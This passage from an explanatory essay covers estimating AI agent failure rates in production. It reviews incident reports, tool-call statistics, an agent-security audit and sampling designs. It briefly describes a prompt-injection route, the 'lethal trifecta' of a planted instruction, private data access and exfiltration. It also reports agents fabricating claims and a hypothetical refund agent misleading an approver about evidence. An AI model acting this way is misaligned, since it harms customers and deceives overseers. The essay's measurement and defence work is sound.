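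- The assistant saw a list of recent research papers and announced a software release that had never happened.

An ordinary script produced the fourth fabrication. When a language model call failed, the script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it.

Most of the other incidents depended on the particular installation. A public benchmark wouldn't include Wu's schedule or backup drive, and a job that never starts leaves no trajectory to grade. One incident falls in between. The assistant finished a task and saved a note in a file that its software used for control messages. For the next 13 hours, the software deleted the text of every reply to the user. A benchmark that stopped when the task was finished might have recorded a success.

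Wu left out failures that were obvious when they happened, such as crashes. Some of those might be easy to reproduce in a test, so three out of 22 is not an estimate of how many production failures benchmarks can cover.

Hidden faults can distort benchmarks too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a test harness that hid an error when a model rejected one of its settings. Every task stopped after one model call and counted as a failure, although the log looked plausible. Anyone who read only the score would have blamed the agent for the harness's fault.

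### Counts from developers' own traffic

Developers can see far more sessions than one operator can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API, along with sessions of the company's own product, Claude Code. In the table, a turn runs from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops.

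| What Anthropic measured | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that appear irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% | API tool calls |
| Calls by agents that appear to have a safeguard | 80% | API tool calls |
| Calls that appear to involve a person | 73% | API tool calls |
| Interruptions by users with around 10 sessions | 5% | Claude Code turns |
| Interruptions by more experienced users | about 9% | Claude Code turns |

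The 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, is the share of actions that were irreversible, which is only one component of risk. An email to a customer is irreversible even when it's correct, and nobody counted how many of these actions were mistakes. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules kept researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Checks on other data showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the 73% figure for human involvement as an upper limit.

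The sample also mixes real work with tests. Anthropic can't tell whether a customer's agent placed a financial trade or only simulated one, and it believes many of the calls that looked like data theft came from security evaluations. It also can't see what a customer's own software does after a call, such as holding an email until a person approves it.

Sampling by tool call gives long sessions more weight. Suppose 1,000 customer-service sessions each contain five calls, one of them irreversible, while 100 coding sessions each contain 1,000 calls, none irreversible. Irreversible calls would then be 0.95% of all calls, but 91% of sessions would include one. Anthropic can't convert its figure of 0.8% of calls into a share of sessions because it has no reliable way to group API calls by session.

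Interruptions in Claude Code are closer to a count of failures. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. If that share were the same for new and experienced users, new users would interrupt for this reason in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. But some of these interruptions happened because the user had left something out of the request, and users don't interrupt over mistakes they haven't noticed.

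Experienced users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, and step in when something looks wrong. They may be better at spotting errors, or they may give the agent harder work. The interruption rate could therefore rise as users gain experience, even if the agent failed no more often.

Anthropic has the denominator for a per-session failure rate in Claude Code. Its later analysis of who uses the product and for what covered about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. To calculate the rate, Anthropic would also need to define what counts as a failure and check a sample of sessions for it.

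OpenAI's estimate of how often its internal coding agents seriously misbehave is closer to a failure rate, but it is a forecast from simulated sessions rather than a count of what happened in use.

Many companies that deploy agents may not have comparable figures. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Teams relied mainly on people to evaluate 74% of the deployed agents, and 75% of teams used no formal benchmark. Those teams couldn't compare benchmark results with production failures, even if they counted every failure.

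The survey covers practices and doesn't measure failure rates. Participants came partly from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. The survey found that 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. This matters for how well test results carry over to production, because a benchmark that lets an agent work alone for longer gives it more chances to do damage before anyone checks.

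### Failures that researchers triggered on purpose

Researchers without access to production traffic can still check whether a particular factor causes a failure. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines 433 open-source agent systems that developers had packaged in containers, which are bundles of software that a hosting platform can stop and replace at any time. Replacing a container deletes whatever the agent saved inside it. If this happened while the refund agent was waiting for a manager's approval, the agent could lose the request.

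Of the 265 systems that needed to keep such information, the files showed that 37% would lose it in a restart and 42% would lose it when the platform replaced the container. The researchers then ran 12 systems and caused restarts, container replacements and other disruptions. Failures occurred in 14 of the 16 cases where the researchers had predicted them from the files, and in none of the seven where they had predicted no failure.

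This is better evidence than a count of ingredients alone because it shows that the predicted failure usually follows the disruption. It doesn't give a production failure rate, which also depends on how often each platform restarts or replaces the agent. In 87 systems, an interrupted agent might repeat an action such as a payment when it resumes, but Mastouri and colleagues couldn't tell from the files whether the repeat did harm. They would have had to run those systems to find out.

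### From incident reports to a rate

An incident report proves that a failure can happen. The number of reports depends on more than the failure rate:

reports = sessions × failure rate × share of failures that someone discovers and reports

In a hypothetical example, one shop's AI agent handles 1 million sessions and makes 50 unapproved refunds. The shop checks every payment, so it files 50 reports. Another shop's agent handles 100,000 sessions and makes 100 unapproved refunds, but the shop notices only one in ten, so it files 10 reports. The second shop files a fifth as many reports, although its agent's failure rate is 20 times as high.

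Wu doesn't give the number of runs, so the rate of incidents per run is very uncertain. If each of the 40 jobs ran once a day for the 55 days of the study, there were 2,200 runs, and 22 incidents would be 1% of them. If each job ran every hour, there were 52,800 runs, and the figure would be 0.04%. Even the number of runs wouldn't be enough to calculate the share that failed, because one incident can affect many runs. For example, Wu counts the 13 hours of blank replies as a single incident, however many messages the user sent.

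Publication also skews the record toward failures found in testing. AI companies examine their own tests closely and sometimes publish what they find, while a shop may have no reason to announce a refund its agent got wrong. So although only one of the incidents in Bouke's audit happened in deployment, that doesn't mean agents rarely fail there.

Reports also leave out kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. The Good-Turing estimator, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures observed. If each of Wu's 22 incidents is its own kind, the chance is 22/22, or 100%. If the five classes are the kinds, only one of them, operating system quirks, has a single incident, so the chance is 1/22, or about 5%. Both estimates assume that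 the system stays the same, whereas Wu kept repairing it.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to agents. Its method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure, and the developer can recheck the limit after every session without invalidating it. The developer decides when two failures are the same kind, for example when one repair would prevent both. A collection of incident reports isn't enough for this method, which needs a sample that includes sessions where nothing went wrong.

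## What may an audit of public material claim, and what would a production estimate require?

Most outside auditors can't get a sample of real sessions that includes the ones where nothing went wrong. They can still make useful claims from public material if they have the evidence each claim requires.

| Claim | Example for the refund agent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The ingredient exists | A published refund tool has no approval check | One confirmed case |
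| It has a stated share in a named collection | 10% of the refund tools in one directory have no check | A full count or a random sample, plus the detector's error rates |
| One collection has more than another | Directory B has a larger share than directory A | The same unit and detector, with similar errors in both |
| The failure can happen | An agent with this tool paid without approval in a test | Runs of the agent |
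| Production systems fail at a stated rate | 5 in 100,000 sessions end in an unapproved refund | A random sample of real sessions |
| The ingredient causes the failure | Adding the check prevents unapproved refunds | A comparison that changes only the ingredient |

An audit that only reads code, settings or listings can support claims that something exists, what share of the material has it, and how collections compare. Comparisons can mislead, because the same detector can make different errors in two collections. Suppose 2% of the tools in each of two directories, A and B, are bad. The detector catches all of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless tools in A and 10% of those in B. It will flag 6.9% of A and 11.8% of B, so the share of bad tools will appear 1.7 times as high in B even though it is the same in both.

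To show that a failure can happen, someone has to run the agent or find the failure in recorded runs. The result holds for that setup. Estimating how often the failure happens in production requires real sessions, no matter how many test runs there are.

What causes failures is a separate question from how often they occur. Ying and colleagues showed that restoring a missing rule cut failures from 62% to zero in their test, but they did not know how often rules go missing in production. A company could also know its exact failure rate without knowing the cause. Santos-Grueiro does not claim to establish a production rate or a cause from the four corpora in his audit.

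### The AI Risk Quadrant report

Some audits also make claims about production. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 commercial agents in ten classes, including coding, browser and customer service agents, and claims that "one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production".

The claim rests on the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for three capabilities: reading text from outsiders, reaching private data and sending data out. An agent with all three could read a planted instruction, fetch a customer's records and send them to an attacker. Neelou and colleagues found the trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* repeated the finding and called the assessment independent.

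Adversa AI, the security company that publishes the report, describes how it scores the agents. A series of AI programs collects vendors' documents, vulnerability records and published research on each agent, then builds a profile and calculates scores. Other automated steps check the scores against the sources, and people review the results these steps flag. No stage involves attacking the agents.

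The method records the trifecta whenever an agent has the three capabilities, however well its defences work. An agent that asks for approval before sending anything counts the same as one that sends without asking. The method can therefore miss large differences in how often attacks succeed. In Debenedetti and colleagues' results, the success rate of one attack ranged from 1% to 48% across ten models.

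| Claim in the report | What the researchers observed | What they or a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of agents have the trifecta | Public sources describe the three capabilities in 98 of 100 chosen products | Customers' own setups have them too |
| One hostile document can compromise almost any agent | Published attacks on some agents | The attacks would work on nearly all the others |
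| Tool execution explains 76% of the variation in potential damage | Two scores from the same method rise together | Agents that run tools do more harm in use |
| 83% of claimed defences lack public evidence | No published tests, open code or certification support them | The defences don't work |

The claim about defences comes closest to what an audit of public material can establish, because it is about public evidence. The 76% figure is less informative because the damage score already includes code execution, file access and network access, so the two scores would rise together even if nobody had misused an agent.

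The words "in production" also go beyond the evidence. The scores describe each product's documented default settings, and Neelou and colleagues stress that customers' setups can differ greatly from what the vendor ships. A customer may add a sandbox, or connect the agent to more private data. Nor is 98% an estimate for all commercial agents, because the selection criteria favour agents that have the trifecta. To qualify, an agent needed at least two of four capabilities, which include tool use and autonomous action, and enough public security evidence to score.

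The trifecta also barely distinguishes these 100 agents. The attack surface score runs from 1 to 10, and the method gives every agent with the trifecta at least 4.8. Forty-nine agents score below 5, which counts as low. At most two of them can lack the trifecta, so at least 47 score from 4.8 to just under 5. The report therefore puts nearly half of the agents in its "low attack surface" groups, although it also claims that one document could compromise almost all of them.

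The overall score isn't an estimate of harm either. With A for attack surface, B for potential damage and D for defences, the formula is:

score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

Adversa AI intends its score to reward capability that a company can safely adopt, and higher scores are meant to be better. An agent with no defences (D = 0) and an attack surface of 6 scores 1.8 if its potential damage is 4, and 3.6 if its potential damage is 8. Doubling the damage it could do therefore moves it from the "critical" risk band to the milder "high" band. A buyer who reads the score as a risk forecast could choose the more dangerous of two undefended agents.

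Neelou and colleagues concede that attacks that go all the way from a planted instruction to a harmful action are "still mostly lab-demonstrated". The real-world compromises they could confirm came mainly through connectors, marketplaces and software packages. They rightly add that a lack of observed attacks doesn't prove safety, since little-studied agents have short records, but this is a reason to call the rate unknown.

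Adversa AI, the report's publisher, has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a platform that records what coding agents do and stops dangerous actions, and the report places coding agents among its two riskiest classes. All three lead authors list an affiliation with the company, which names Polyakov as its co-founder and chief technology officer. The contributors also include people from NIST, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and anyone can check the published scoring rules. The commercial interest is a reason to look for the evidence behind the strongest claim, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

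The evidence supports only the claim that, in their documented default settings, 98 of 100 selected agents can read outsiders' text, reach private data and send data out. To claim more, the researchers would have to give each agent a hostile document and count how many leak data.

### Acting before anyone knows the rate

A company may still be right to remove an ingredient before anyone has measured the failure rate. Suppose an approval check would cost the refund shop $5,000 a year, including staff time, and an attacker who found the unchecked tool could take $500,000. If the check would prevent that loss, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is more than 1% a year. The shop doesn't need to know the exact chance, only whether it can be confident that the chance is below 1%.

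An organization's own clean record is weak evidence that a rare failure won't happen, because an event with a 1% chance each year is absent from about 95% of five-year records. Even a long clean record could be misleading, since attackers may change their methods once they learn that a weakness exists. When a fix is cheap and the possible loss is large, it isn't worth waiting for a measured rate before making the fix.

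The argument is weaker when the ingredient helps make the agent useful. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, see private mail and send replies, so removing any part of the trifecta would severely limit it. Neelou and colleagues accept this, and recommend inspecting outgoing traffic and giving each task only the permissions it needs.

The fix also has to work, which is a reason to prefer a check in the harness to another sentence in the context. A company that can afford only a few fixes needs to know which failures are common. The compromises that Neelou and colleagues could confirm came mainly through connectors, marketplaces and software packages, so the company may do better to pay for vetting these before it pays for filters for planted instructions.

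### Defining and drawing the sample

To estimate its actual failure rate, the shop first has to define the population, for example every customer session that the live refund agent handled in October, excluding staff tests. Here the unit is a session, and a failure is a refund that the policy didn't allow. The shop should set these definitions before looking at any results.

The production estimate then needs a probability sample, in which every session has a known chance of selection above zero. The simplest method is to number all the sessions and pick some at random. A sample of complaints, or of sessions that staff happened to open, wouldn't qualify. The list must include sessions that crashed or that customers abandoned, because failures may be more common there. It should also cover the whole month, since a change in the agent's instructions could change the failure rate partway through.

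The records of one session may be split across several systems. The model provider has the model's replies, the shop's harness has the tool requests, and a payment company has the refund record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), lists logging across distributed systems among the obstacles to monitoring. The shop therefore needs one session number that all the systems share, and it should report how many sampled sessions have missing records.

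### Recording what the model saw

A transcript doesn't show whether the approval rule was in the context when the agent requested the refund. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the harness write a short record, called a manifest, each time it assembles a context. The manifest would contain:

- the rules in force and the rules that reached the model
- a digital fingerprint of each rule's wording
- a check that each rule still refers to the right customer, order or action
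- the number of tokens used for rules and for other material
- whether the harness stopped because the rules didn't fit

A changed fingerprint shows that the rules' wording changed, but someone has to read them to tell whether the new version is more permissive.

The harness also has to select rules before the model requests an action. Santos-Grueiro proposes including every rule that could apply to any action open to the model, then working out which rules apply to the action it requests. The shop needs both lists. If a customer only asks about a parcel, a missing refund rule is a fault in the harness, but it didn't affect that session's outcome.

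For each forbidden action, the log should record separately whether the model requested it, whether a guard blocked it and whether it took effect. If a shop logs only completed refunds while its guard blocks a hundred bad requests a day from the model, it could see no failures until the guard breaks. Santos-Grueiro also counts malformed replies, needless refusals and sessions without action as separate outcomes, which keeps them in the denominator.

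### How many sessions

The required number of sessions depends mainly on how rare the failure is. If p is the failure rate and the sessions are independent, the shop needs about 3/p sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This is the rule of three in reverse. To estimate the rate within a relative margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs about:

n = (1.96 / d)² / p

| True rate | To see at least one failure | To estimate within 50% | To estimate within 20% |
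|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 9.6 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 15 million | 96 million |

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 1.5 million sessions should contain about 15 failures. The formula is approximate with so few events, and an exact interval around 15 runs from 8.4 to 24.7, or from 44% below to 65% above.

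Comparing two agents takes even more data. If one agent fails once in 100,000 sessions and the other fails twice, the shop would need about 2.4 million sessions with each agent for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

These figures assume that the shop recognises every failure in its sample. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they searched about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The lowest rate they could confidently detect was therefore 0.00286%, nearly seven times what the rule of three gives for the same sample. On their assumptions, a failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions would take 2 million sessions to find, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three.

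Clustering raises the numbers again. Suppose researchers want a rate for all shops that use refund agents, and they draw sessions from a sample of shops. Sessions from one shop share a harness, a policy and perhaps a fault, so each additional session from that shop adds less information than a session from a new one. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the required sample:

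design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of sessions from each shop. The correlation r is 0 if two sessions from the same shop are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all of a shop's sessions have the same outcome.

| Sessions per shop (r = 0.002) | Design effect | To see at least one failure | To estimate within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| 500 | 2 | 600,000 | 3.1 million |
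| 5,000 | 11 | 3.3 million | 17 million |

The table treats the design effect as a multiplier, which is only a rough guide when failures are very rare. But it shows why researchers should sample more shops and take fewer sessions from each. With only 200 shops, no number of sessions would give them more information about other shops than 100,000 independent sessions would (200 / 0.002). That limit does not apply if they only want to know about those 200 shops.

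Failures also cluster within one shop. A faulty software update could cause 15 bad refunds in an afternoon, but those refunds would be little evidence of how often faulty updates happen.

### A two-stage sample

Nobody can read all 1.5 million sessions, but the shop can count some failures without reading them. For example, it can compare every refund with the approval records and count the unapproved ones exactly, without sampling.

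Other failures leave the database looking correct. Neelou and colleagues point out that an agent asking for approval may choose what evidence the approver sees. Suppose the refund agent tells a staff member that a parcel never arrived, when the customer said only that it was late. The approval is on file, so only someone who reads the session will find the problem.

To count such refunds, the shop can run a lightweight detector on every session and have people review random samples of both flagged and unflagged sessions. Suppose the detector flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 sessions.

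| | Sessions | Reviewed | Failures found | Sessions each reviewed one represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 | 198 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 41 | | 598 |

The estimated rate is 598 in a million, or about 0.06%. A third of it comes from a single session, the only failure the reviewers found among the unflagged sessions. The estimate would have been 400 in a million if they had found none and 796 if they had found two.

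Most of the uncertainty comes from the second row, the unflagged sessions. Their 95% interval runs from 5 to 1,100 failures, compared with about 290 to 540 for the flagged sessions, so reviewing more flagged sessions would hardly reduce the uncertainty. Because one misjudged unflagged session could change the estimate by 198 failures, two people should independently read every apparent failure among the unflagged sessions and a sample of the apparent successes.

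Even if a review of 5,000 unflagged sessions found no failures, there could still be up to 594 missed failures, by the rule of three. This design therefore can't confirm a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000, which would mean only ten failures in a million sessions.

The shop can narrow its estimate without hiring more reviewers. A misdescribed refund can occur only in a session where the agent paid a refund, and the payment records identify those sessions. If only 100,000 of the unflagged sessions include a refund, the reviewers can ignore the other 890,000. Each session they read then represents 20 sessions instead of 198. If there really are 198 failures in this group, they should find about ten, and the interval would shrink to roughly 100 to 370.

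Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for very rare failures: oversample the conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correct for the oversampling. The correction works only if every kind of session has some chance of being selected, or if the shop knows, as it does here, that the excluded sessions can't contain the failure.

### From a rate to a cause

The manifests would let the shop compare sessions that lost the approval rule with sessions that kept it. If the sessions that lost it fail more often, the missing rule may be the reason. But long conversations are more likely to lose a rule, and they may also involve angrier customers or more complicated orders, which could cause failures too.

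A randomised test would separate these explanations. The shop could replay recorded sessions with simulated tools and remove the rule from a random half, leaving the model, tools and request unchanged. It would then count how often the agent requests a forbidden refund in each half. No customer would be exposed to the missing rule, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated tools are.

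### Privacy and outside access

Customer sessions contain names, addresses and sometimes bank details. Williams and colleagues automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying details before their analysis, and published only aggregate results. They also relied on users who consented, which further protects privacy but risks the same volunteer bias as in UK Biobank.

A company could publish how often its harness loses rules without revealing what any customer wrote, because a manifest can consist of rule numbers, fingerprints and token counts. Santos-Grueiro partly used this approach, replaying public histories from stored token counts instead of the text. Judging whether the agent misled someone requires the text, but reviewers can read it on the company's own computers and release only the counts.

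Outside researchers could help estimate a company's production failure rate by defining failure, choosing sessions at random and reading a subset under a confidentiality agreement. They would choose the sessions themselves because the company could leave out embarrassing ones. The company could also omit sessions from the list they choose from, so the researchers should compare the list's total with something harder to alter, such as billing records. They would publish the number of sessions at each stage, including those with missing records, so that others could check the estimate.

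Companies could also register forecasts before a release and publish the outcomes afterwards, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. This let readers see a mistake that worked in the researchers' favour: the registered rate of fabricated facts for the previous model was 74 per 100,000 replies, but the correct figure was 267.7. The mistake made the simulation seem slightly, though not significantly, better than assuming no change, when it was actually slightly worse. Registration doesn't give outsiders the underlying data, but it makes it harder for a company to change its forecast or quietly drop a bad result.

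Companies that deploy agents are another possible source. A shop holds its own customers' sessions and payment records, so it may be able to share counts without the model developer's help. Several shops using the same definition of failure could pool their results and give researchers the larger number of clusters they need.

Rao and colleagues found few established methods for monitoring deployed AI and little sharing of data or incident reports. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Their report collects experts' views and doesn't measure how common these problems are. It also leaves open who should do the monitoring and how often.

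Researchers without a company's cooperation could ask users to donate agent sessions, including tool calls and results. Someone would then have to check failure rates in these sessions against those in production, as OpenAI did with WildChat for chat. Williams and colleagues say public data on agents would need its own validation, which only a company with production records can provide.
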